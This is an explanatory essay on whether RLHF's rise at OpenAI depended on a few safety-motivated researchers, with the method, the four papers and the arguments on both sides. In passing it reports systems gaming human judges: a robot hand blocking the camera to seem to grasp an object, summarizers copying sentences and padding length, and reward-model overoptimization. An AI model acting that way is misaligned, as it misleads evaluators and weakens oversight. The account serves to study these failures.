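# Whether RLHF's rise at OpenAI depended on a few safety-motivated researchers

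## What RLHF is, and what it would mean for it to depend on a few people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things, a formula gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training shifts the program toward whatever scored well. That works for a video game, which already has a score, but nobody has a formula for a good summary. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as a set of techniques that use human feedback to avoid designing a complicated reward. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely heavily on RLHF.

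Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied RLHF to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and by 2022 to InstructGPT, a language model for paying customers. Most of that work came from teams whose stated purpose was AI safety, which here means roughly making sure that AI systems, including ones much more powerful than today's, do what people want. People who argue about whether the work would have happened without those teams are often arguing about different things, and it is hard to see which without knowing how RLHF works.

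### How the method works

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the first of this work, describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The robot begins by moving at random. Every so often a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A separate program, the reward model, searches for a scoring rule that would explain the choices so far. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to raise its score, and the person compares clips of the new behavior. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

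RLHF uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge everything the system does. During that hour the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the person judged a small fraction of it and the reward model predicted their judgments of the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the post. They asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because the comparisons were more consistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same problem with scores when they applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

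Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things on the basis of pairwise contests. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32, exp(0.2) is about 1.22, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and a difference of 1 here equals about 174 Elo points.

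Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until its predictions fit the choices people made. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty for the 73% prediction is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or swaps their order. After a few thousand comparisons, the scores start to track what people like. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which would turn the 73% into about 71%.

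With language models, the outputs are pieces of text. The details of the comparison changed from project to project, but the formula stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers (people paid to judge outputs) to pick the best of four. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed them two summaries at a time. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons from one reading.

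A more important difference is that a language model does not start out moving at random. It is a pretrained model, meaning that its developers have already trained it to predict the next piece of text on a huge amount of writing, and it can produce fluent prose before any human feedback arrives. Reinforcement learning can easily wreck that. The reward model has only seen a limited range of text, and a system that chases its score hard enough will find strange outputs that it overrates. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, a device they took from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

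R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this response, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The reward is the score minus a penalty that grows as the response becomes more likely than it was at the start. Suppose a response scores 1.2 and β is 0.1, a value made up for this example. If training has made the response 20 times likelier, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, and the reward is 0.90. If training has made it a million times likelier, the penalty is 1.38 and the reward falls below zero. Collapsing onto one odd phrase therefore no longer raises the reward unless the reward model scores that phrase very highly.

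Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In some of their tasks, labelers judged only the style of a text, so the penalty also had to keep it coherent and on topic. A coding mistake showed that the reward and the penalty have separate effects. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recounts that a bug flipped the sign of both. The model stayed fluent but learned to produce the text that labelers rated lowest, which was sexually explicit.

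The actual training against R uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small, restrained steps. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, also moved the starting point. They measured drift from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training on good examples that it learns to imitate. So the full InstructGPT recipe runs as follows:

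1. Labelers write example answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, learns to imitate them.
2. Labelers rank several of the resulting model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trains the imitating model to score well with the reward model, minus the penalty for drifting.

Ouyang and colleagues mixed some ordinary next-word training into the last step, because without it the model got worse at some standard language tasks.

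Some people use the name RLHF for less than this recipe, and others use it for more. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where one commenter complained that the term was becoming confusing. Some people mean PPO against a reward model. Others mean any reinforcement learning in which human reviewers supply the reward signal, and the commenter would include an OpenAI procedure that fine-tuned a model on the outputs reviewers had rated highest. The narrow sense fits all four of OpenAI's main papers, if one allows for different reinforcement learning algorithms in 2017. Someone who says that RLHF was bound to happen may well mean the broad sense.

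### Four papers and their teams

| Date | Paper | Domain | Team | Lead | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Atari games, simulated robots | OpenAI's safety team, with DeepMind's | None stated; Christiano is first author | 6 |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2: continuing text in a given style, summarizing | Reflection | Geoffrey Irving | 8 |
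| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summarizing Reddit posts | Reflection | Paul Christiano | 9 |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions from customers of OpenAI's API | Alignment | Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe | 20 |

The API in the last row is the paid service through which customers used OpenAI's language models. The 2020 and 2022 entries come from footnotes in the papers. The 2019 entry takes a little inference because Ziegler and colleagues name no team. *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving's slides from April 2019, lists Reflection as one of four safety subteams, with the job of learning what humans want by asking them questions. The others were Clarity (looking inside neural networks), Robustness and Foresight (how networks scale). Irving mentions in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team.

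Only half of the 2017 team worked at OpenAI. DeepMind (2017) credits the work to a collaboration between three of its own people (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) and three at OpenAI (Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown). So Leike was at a rival lab when he worked on the first paper, and by the last one he had moved to OpenAI and was helping to run the team.

Christiano is the only person on all four author lists. Amodei is on the first three and Jeff Wu on the last three. The four papers have 29 different authors, 19 of whom appear only once. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, Christiano had left OpenAI too, and the paper lists his affiliation as the Alignment Research Center. He is the most obvious person on whom RLHF's rise might have depended, which is a reason to look harder at him but does not yet show that anything depended on him.

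### What "depended on" could mean

Saying that something depended on a person is a claim about what would have happened if that person had not acted. Philosophers and historians call this a counterfactual. Suppose the elevator in an apartment building breaks on a Monday morning. Ana phones the repair company at nine, and a mechanic arrives at ten and replaces the worn part. The counterfactual is the same Monday without Ana's call.

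Now suppose two of her neighbors phone the company at eleven, not knowing about Ana's call, and either of their calls would have brought a mechanic. The repair is then overdetermined, meaning it has several causes that would each have been enough. Ana's call wasn't necessary, but it got the elevator fixed two hours sooner, which matters a lot to anyone on the ninth floor with a stroller. Perhaps the neighbors would have asked for a quick reset where Ana insisted on a new part, or one of them would have called a different company.

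The same separation applies to RLHF, and much of the disagreement about it comes from running together four questions.

Whether anyone would have adopted RLHF at all is the easiest question to answer yes to, and the least informative. Given enough time, somebody tries most workable ideas, and RLHF needs only a pretrained model, paid judges and a standard training algorithm. Christiano himself wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it becomes "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it" as the method grows more useful.

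Dependence can be a matter of timing. Another reader concluded from Christiano's remark that if others would have done the work anyway, his own contribution must have been neutral. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering the main effect anything has is to speed things up. He seems clearly right about the logic. An event can be inevitable by 2025 and still have happened in 2022 because of particular people. We then need to estimate how long the delay would have been without them, since three months would be a very different finding from three years.

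Evidence on whether RLHF depended on a few people has to concern the specific technique, because a company could have used human data in other ways to make its language model follow instructions. It could have stopped at the first step of the InstructGPT recipe and paid for more example answers. Or it could have fine-tuned on the outputs that reviewers liked best, with no reward model or PPO, a method that counts as RLHF on the broad definition. So evidence that OpenAI would have used human data without its safety teams does not show that it would have used a reward model trained on comparisons.

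Without its safety-motivated researchers, OpenAI might still have built RLHF with a different team, or copied it from another lab. The 2017 paper already had as many authors from DeepMind as from OpenAI. If DeepMind had made up for a delay at OpenAI, the AI field as a whole would not have been delayed, but OpenAI's history would have been very different, because the company would have been following another lab's method on the way to its first products.

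People also rarely state what they are removing from the imagined world. One could imagine that Christiano never joined OpenAI, in which case he might well have pursued the idea somewhere else. One could imagine OpenAI with no safety team, so that the same salaries went to other researchers with other plans. Or one could keep every person in place and remove only their worry about advanced AI. These three counterfactuals could have different outcomes. The second is closest to what people usually mean when they credit "the safety team", and it is also the hardest to assess, because it requires guessing what the replacements would have worked on.

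### "A few" and "safety-motivated"

An author list is weak evidence about who was indispensable. Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and Ziegler randomized the order of their names on the 2020 paper, so people now cite it as Stiennon's by chance. Irving, who had led the Reflection team, appears only in that paper's acknowledgments, for his guidance on earlier iterations of the project. Daniel Ziegler was first author in 2019, but in the 2022 paper he appears only in the acknowledgments, where Ouyang and colleagues thank him for help with infrastructure. Alex Ray is in the byline of OpenAI's 2017 post and is an author of the 2022 paper, but not of the 2017 paper.

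A person can be essential to the work as it happened and still be easy to replace. Ouyang and colleagues thank their labelers as people "without whom this work would not have been possible". That is true, but InstructGPT didn't depend on those forty or so contractors in particular, because OpenAI could have hired others. The same test applies to researchers, though the answer may differ. The project would have failed without its training code, but it depended on the person who wrote that code only if no other engineer at OpenAI could and would have written it.

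As the group grows, the claim also becomes safer but has less to do with "a few" people. It is bold to claim that RLHF at OpenAI depended on Paul Christiano. Claiming that it depended on the 29 people who wrote the four papers is nearly trivial, since removing all of them would also remove a good part of OpenAI's language model research. The interesting versions concern a group of intermediate size, perhaps the ten people who appear on two or more of the papers or the handful who led teams.

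Motives are even harder to establish, though the record is good for teams. OpenAI described the 2017 work as representative of what its safety team did, and Irving's slides give the aim of the Reflection team's approach as training aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning very capable AI that is moral and honest and accepts correction. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". But in a 2019 post, OpenAI called applying reward learning to language important from "both a capability and safety perspective". The capability reason was that reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that supervised learning would miss, and the safety reason was that it allows training on criteria such as not lying. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. They distinguished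 their own project by its purpose, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems, but that is hard to check from outside.

None of this settles what motivated any individual author. Alec Radford co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, but his best-known work at OpenAI, generative pretraining of language models, had "no relationship to alignment", according to a reply in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. John Schulman's motives are harder to classify. He was first author of the PPO paper and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 with Amodei, Christiano and others. In the same discussion, Christiano offered Schulman's team as an example of people who would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. A critic replied that Schulman had a safety motivation himself, so his example could not show that the method would have been developed regardless.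 As far as one can tell, both descriptions of Schulman are accurate.

Safety concerns matter to the counterfactual only if they changed what researchers did. A researcher who worries about advanced AI but would have worked on reward models anyway, out of curiosity or because a product needed them, adds nothing to the case that those concerns were necessary. The concerns matter where they led people to do the work before anyone had another reason to. In 2017, the work included teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no customers.

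## The case that a few safety researchers made RLHF happen

Paul Christiano wanted to train AI systems on human judgments years before OpenAI had a product, and his reasons concerned systems far more capable than those he was working with. Between 2017 and 2020, he, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving turned the idea into a working method at OpenAI. One attempt to apply it to language failed, and another produced an expensive model that mostly copied sentences from its input. By the time OpenAI had customers who wanted its models to follow instructions, it already had people who knew how to run RLHF. Much of this account comes from the researchers' later statements, but their papers from the time are consistent with most of it.

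### What Christiano wanted it for

Christiano has held since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the system to take the actions they rate highly. Other approaches involved formally defining what humans value, or what it would mean for a system to accept correction. Christiano did not expect the simple version of his approach to be enough. People are often bad at judging consequences, and a powerful system might behave well until it could gain by misbehaving, then do damage before anyone could step in. But many of the remedies for these problems also required a system to learn from a small number of judgments that were hard to obtain, and nobody had shown that this worked on anything very complicated.

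Christiano recalls that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so did many alignment researchers. He calls their reasons boring because they had nothing to do with the difficulties that interested him. People who think a method will never be practical have little reason to study how it would fail later, and Christiano worked on RLHF partly to get others interested in those later failures.

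This is his recollection, and it may make the field sound more uniformly skeptical than it was. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research in which systems learned from people's ratings or rankings, though on much simpler tasks, so some researchers evidently thought the idea worth pursuing.

One of Christiano's early posts contains most of the 2017 design. He imagined a question-answering system that people train by scoring its answers. To reduce the human scoring needed, he suggested training what later became the reward model alongside the system. He wasn't sure whether people should score answers or compare them, but he saw that scores, unlike comparisons, would need constant adjustment as the system improved. He also wanted to ask people only about the most informative cases. The 2017 experiments used all of these ideas, although selecting questions this way hurt performance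 on some tasks.

The simple method was a step towards what Christiano called iterated amplification. Human judgments are useless as a training signal when a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose building the signal from solutions to easier subproblems. Christiano described the procedure in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours while he was working at OpenAI. A person first trains a weak AI system, which is manageable because the person is smarter than the system. Once the system is about as capable as the person, several copies of it become the person's assistants. With their help, the person can judge a system smarter than the person or any one assistant, and that system then supplies the next set of assistants.

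Suppose an inspector has to check a bridge design. One person can't check all of it, but an inspector with twenty AI assistants can give one the load calculations and another the soil survey, then combine their answers. Training the AI system to satisfy the whole group improves the system, and twenty copies of the improved system make a better group. Towards the end the person does very little, and the hope is that each step keeps the system aligned and the overseer more capable than it. Every round depends on learning from judgments that take a lot of work to produce, since each one needs a person and many assistants. RLHF also learns from human judgments, but the person makes them without the assistants.

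Christiano was motivated by the long-term future rather than by any product. He told 80,000 Hours that he came to AI from a utilitarian concern for very large future populations. When he asked which features of the present could permanently change the course of civilization, one answer was a botched handover from humans to AI systems with different goals. He also cared whether the methods were useful. He expected competition to push people towards whatever AI worked best, even if it did not reliably do what they wanted, and he saw technical progress that removed this trade-off as one way out. On that view, a safety method that also made AI systems more useful was serving its purpose.

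Irving came to RLHF from a different scheme, debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides who won. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that he, Christiano and Amodei had been working on safety algorithms as thought experiments and toy mathematical models. They then wanted to try the ones in which people and machines talk problems through, and they needed language models to do that.

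Amodei gave a shorter account later, after leaving OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he describes the founders as people who had known the arguments about AI safety for years, and lists the original work on human preferences among the things they had worked on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he also says that he and his future co-founders developed RLHF to control AI models better. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, so its chief executive has an interest in telling the story this way. But he gave much the same reason in June 2017, before Anthropic existed. He, Christiano and Alex Ray opened OpenAI's announcement of the first experiments by arguing that people should not have to write goals for AI systems by hand, because getting a complex goal slightly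 wrong can lead to dangerous behavior.

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered leaving people out of the first project. A program could have answered the comparisons using a reward known in advance, which would have shown that a system can learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. That was probably good advice, because a simulated judge that never got bored or confused would not have persuaded anyone who doubted that enough human feedback was affordable.

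In the end the team, half of it from DeepMind, did both. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and had them compare clips. The contractors could pick one, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. To see how much performance they lost by relying on human answers, the researchers also trained some systems on answers from a program that knew the true reward, and others by ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.

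Eight of the tasks used simulated robots. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched ones that had learned from the true reward, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, with a robot called Ant, the humans did better. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved a useful hint. The human results are weaker evidence than they seem, since each comes from a single run, and on two of the eight tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

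The seven Atari games were harder, and the contractors answered 5,500 comparisons for each. On Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. On Breakout and Space Invaders, systems trained on the program's answers improved a good deal but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of the program's answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of them. In Qbert, the system trained by people never beat the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two are hard to make sense of. Human answers worked better on Enduro, a racing game. A system playing at random rarely passes another car, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

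The most direct reply to the doubters is a footnote on costs. Training on one Atari game took about a day and $25 of computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on human feedback would soon stop mattering, because computing already cost about as much as the feedback.

The team also tried tasks that have no score, the kind the method was designed for. Besides the backflip, it taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and taught a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic after about 1,300. The researchers did all the judging themselves, so the results show what an attentive expert can teach in an hour but are weaker evidence of what contractors can. According to the same post, OpenAI's researchers once spent two hours writing a reward formula for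 the backflip and got a clumsier flip than the one trained from comparisons.

These tasks also show why someone thinking about more capable AI would want human judgments rather than examples. A system can imitate people on tasks they can demonstrate. Nobody can demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape, but anyone can recognize a backflip. Christiano and colleagues listed the ability to learn such tasks first among the things they wanted from the method. A team that only wanted to reproduce things people already do well would have had less reason to require this.

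Some of the failures were the kind Christiano had expected. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the start of training, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, an easy fix when the judges can see the whole scene and already know the right answer.

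### The language prototype and Irving's team

Christiano thought language models were the most important place to try RLHF next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a text-processing design that the transformer has since replaced. The results weren't promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and an early prototype of amplification by the end of that year. By his estimate, both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

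Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and Christiano recalls that Irving had more conviction about language than he did. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. Some of the people involved say OpenAI developed GPT-2 partly to have a model good enough for RLHF. Probably the best evidence for Irving's individual importance is that he put more people on the problem when the first language project had failed and its author was behind schedule.

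The work also needed colleagues with interests other than safety. Radford, the pretraining specialist, worked on both the failed prototype and the later papers. If OpenAI could not have done without him, it is harder to describe the people it depended on as a group of safety researchers.

### Smart copiers, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In their first tasks, which concerned style, the model continued a short book excerpt by a sentence or so. Labelers rewarded "positive and happy" continuations in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in another.

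This worked with very little data. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time for vivid description and 88% for cheerfulness, in a test on 1,024 excerpts with three labelers each. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model to score well on a classifier that had learned to recognize positive writing from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time, so those comparisons captured something about cheerfulness that the classifier missed.

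Summaries were much harder. Irving told Filan that the team chose them because the task seemed self-contained, so a judge would need only the article and the summary. He later decided that this was wrong, since a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency using information that the article may not contain. The team used news articles and Reddit posts and collected 60,000 labels for each. This time it gathered the labels during training, so that labelers were always judging summaries close to what the current model would write.

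Labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the untuned model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% on news. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues called this "worrisome", with reason, because the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. They called such models "smart copiers" because the models chose what to copy. For example, the Reddit model started its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with something like "hi" or "hello".

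The researchers then compared the tuned model with a program that copies the first three sentences of each text. Labelers preferred the model only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news. They also preferred the three copied sentences to the human summaries, 97% of the time on Reddit.

Copied sentences are usually accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, the model that copied was accurate on 26 for Reddit posts and 29 for news, while a model trained only to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so the model that copied was in a sense doing what it was asked. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences to a summary written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mostly checking for copying, since that is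 quick, and admitted that they had failed to catch it. Collecting labels during training had made this worse, because by the time they identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

Irving told Spencer Greenberg in *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024) that in the team's first RLHF work at OpenAI, the model always wrote up to the word limit because people think long answers sound smarter. It then used longer words to make its answers even longer within the limit. Correcting for length removed much of its apparent advantage.

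### Beating the human summaries, 2020

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Many of the 2020 project's choices look like fixes to the 2019 one. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of during training. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking that the labelers' choices matched the researchers' own. They dropped news as the training task because copying the opening of a news article works too well. They also kept only Reddit posts whose human summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so that length would matter less.

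They also used bigger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Training followed the same three steps later used for InstructGPT. The models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and the reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons.

Labelers preferred the 1.3 billion parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7 billion parameter model trained on feedback did better still. Labelers gave its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries. The model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained specifically on news, although all the feedback had been about Reddit posts. Simple copying now did badly on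 the Reddit posts. The set of posts differed slightly from the one used in 2019, but most of the change probably came from the labelers, who no longer rewarded copying.

Part of the feedback models' advantage still came from writing longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, the larger feedback model beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. A more serious problem with using the 61% and 43% figures as evidence for RLHF is that the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the feedback came from labelers the researchers had trained. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to buy an equal amount of good example summaries to test imitation on. They had spent their budget on thousands of hours of labeling, and fine-tuning the larger model with reinforcement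 learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one specialized chip running for most of a year.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is trained too hard to get a high score. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less as training continued. The reward model's predicted scores kept rising, and eventually it favored the summaries that people disliked. A company that wanted a summarizer could stop training earlier, but the researchers were interested in where the problem led. They wrote that they particularly wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and they mentioned training AI systems to help with the judging. That is the idea behind amplification, so they seem to have kept their original purpose through three years of work on robots and Reddit posts.

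### The argument from persistence

OpenAI had good opportunities to give up on RLHF. In mid-2017, the LSTM prototype gave no sign that the method would work on language. In September 2019, after 60,000 labels per dataset, the summarizer lost to a rule a programmer could write in one line. No customer was waiting for either result, because the API didn't open until June 2020. After the 2019 results, someone who only wanted good summaries might well have spent the money on better example summaries instead.

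The team carried on because it was using summaries to develop a system that could learn from human judgments. Debate and amplification both need such a system, even if one experiment disappoints. When labelers were fooled by copied sentences, the researchers even gained a small, easily obtained example of the problem they were worried about. So the safety motive seems to have kept people working when the results and the market gave them little reason to, which is what the case requires.

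It also influenced which technique they kept working on. Christiano has said that one benefit of doing RLHF early was that it pushed people towards something "cleaner and more flexible" than the hackier alternatives, some of which offer no way to adjust the reward. The team's expertise also went directly into the product. Christiano describes the 2020 summarization paper as polishing the earlier result until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it in production, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team. Lowe, Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu all worked on that paper before they worked on the InstructGPT paper.

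This is a good argument, but it makes the group sound more stubborn than it was. The 2019 paper was only a partial failure. It showed that 5,000 comparisons could change a language model's style, which would encourage most researchers, whatever they thought about advanced AI. And after the LSTM prototype, the group returned to language with a much better model, GPT-2, which people outside the safety team had helped build. It is hard to say how much credit goes to persistence and how much to GPT-2.

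The commercial value was also easy to see. Irving acknowledged to Filan that his kind of research has "capability gains attached to it", since getting powerful behavior out of weak human signals is useful to anyone who builds AI. A researcher with no interest in safety could have noticed this in 2019, so the case depends on the claim that nobody else at OpenAI would have acted on it at that point.

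### Whether they could have waited

In 2023, when asked to defend the impact of his work, Christiano named the argument against it that he found most compelling. He said that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well at the scale of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models, so one could have waited until people did RLHF anyway and in the meantime worked on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but said he was off by a factor of about 100.

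He concedes less than he first appears to. RLHF worked in 2020, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but most of what he had wanted it for did not. If he is right, starting early was a poor use of effort from the point of view of safety research. But OpenAI still had the method, and got it just as early as it would have if the reason for starting had been sound. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the work was worthwhile more than the claim that it changed the company's history.

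The word "anyway" does bear on whether RLHF's rise depended on Christiano's team. If others would have done RLHF once it mattered commercially, as he believes, then his team contributed a head start, and the remaining question is how long it was.

Irving began building up his team in 2018 and Stiennon and colleagues published in September 2020, so going from very little to a convincing result took over two years. A team starting when the API opened in June 2020 would probably have been quicker, because it would have had GPT-3 from the first day and customers to tell it what to fix. But it would still have had to write the training code and find out that labelers reward copying and length. A year's delay seems a reasonable middle estimate, though six months or two years would not be surprising. InstructGPT became the default on the API in January 2022, so a delay of a year would have moved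 that to January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

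## The case that OpenAI would have reached RLHF without them

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that RLHF would have happened without him. In early 2023 he wrote that it "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He argued that his group took it up before it was commercially important, and that somebody else would have done it once it was. He was answering people who blamed his work for speeding up dangerous AI, which gave him a reason to believe he was replaceable. But he knew many of the people who might have replaced him, and he has taken the same view when he could easily have claimed more credit.

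In *Paul Christiano* (2023), a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Christiano as the man who led the invention of RLHF. Christiano said that RLHF is very simple and was a natural next step. He pretty much thinks it was going to happen at some point, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". By contrast, he considered his 2023 research crazy or hard enough that nobody else might ever do it, even if it was a good idea.

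### Four premises

The argument needs more than the simplicity of the idea. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. OpenAI would have kept building larger language models, whoever worked on safety.
2. Customers would have wanted those models to follow instructions.
3. OpenAI could have hired people to judge the models' answers.
4. OpenAI employed reinforcement learning experts who would have tried training on those judgments.

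All four are plausible, and each has consequences one can look for.

If OpenAI would have scaled up its models without the safety-motivated researchers, the people doing the scaling should have had reasons unrelated to human feedback. Alec Radford's work on pretraining fits this well. Another of Christiano's opinions fits less well. He thinks the main argument that safety-minded people did harm is that they helped train language models, and that RLHF matters less. If their help made much difference, OpenAI without them would have had a weaker model to apply RLHF to, or the same model later.

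If customer demand alone would have led OpenAI to RLHF, work on following instructions should have begun soon after the API opened in June 2020, and people outside the safety teams should have started some of it. Users did have a problem with the early models. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Schulman explained that these models basically did autocomplete. A question might get more questions back, so users had to write careful prompts with examples. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of InstructGPT's creators, Long Ouyang traced the project to the excitement about using GPT-3 when it came out. So even a member of the safety team could explain the work by customers' interest. But customers want a model that answers the question and don't care how OpenAI trains it.

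The copied summaries of 2019 suggest that a team new to the work could not have got usable comparisons quickly just by hiring labelers and giving them written instructions. Schulman told Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, in 2022 that the quality of the data often matters more than details of the algorithm. He was less worried about random mistakes than about consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. A replacement team could have found labelers in a week, but it would have lacked the two years the Reflection team had spent learning what goes wrong with them.

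If OpenAI's reinforcement learning experts would have tried RLHF without the safety-motivated researchers, we would expect at least one of them to have moved to language models for his own reasons and to have had some route from there to human feedback. We would also expect experts at other companies to have done the same, since they had similar skills and were reading the same papers.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that OpenAI would have arrived at a reward model and PPO. Christiano says others would have done RLHF "or something else equally good", and he thinks the most likely world without RLHF is one where people tried it and hackier methods worked just as well. He adds that later models might be able to predict people's judgments without any new data, in which case a late version of RLHF might have involved much less human feedback. This is a reasonable argument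 that OpenAI would still have had useful products, but it concedes much of the claim that OpenAI would have had RLHF.

Christiano also has a more general reason to doubt that safety researchers made AI much more useful. They are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and adding people to a problem that many others are working on has diminishing returns. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn this argument. The fraction was larger at OpenAI. In 2022 an employee roughly counted 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, which puts alignment at about a fifth, although one critic thought only around 10 people were really doing safety work. In 2018 few people anywhere were training language models on human comparisons, so the point about diminishing returns hardly applies to Irving's team.

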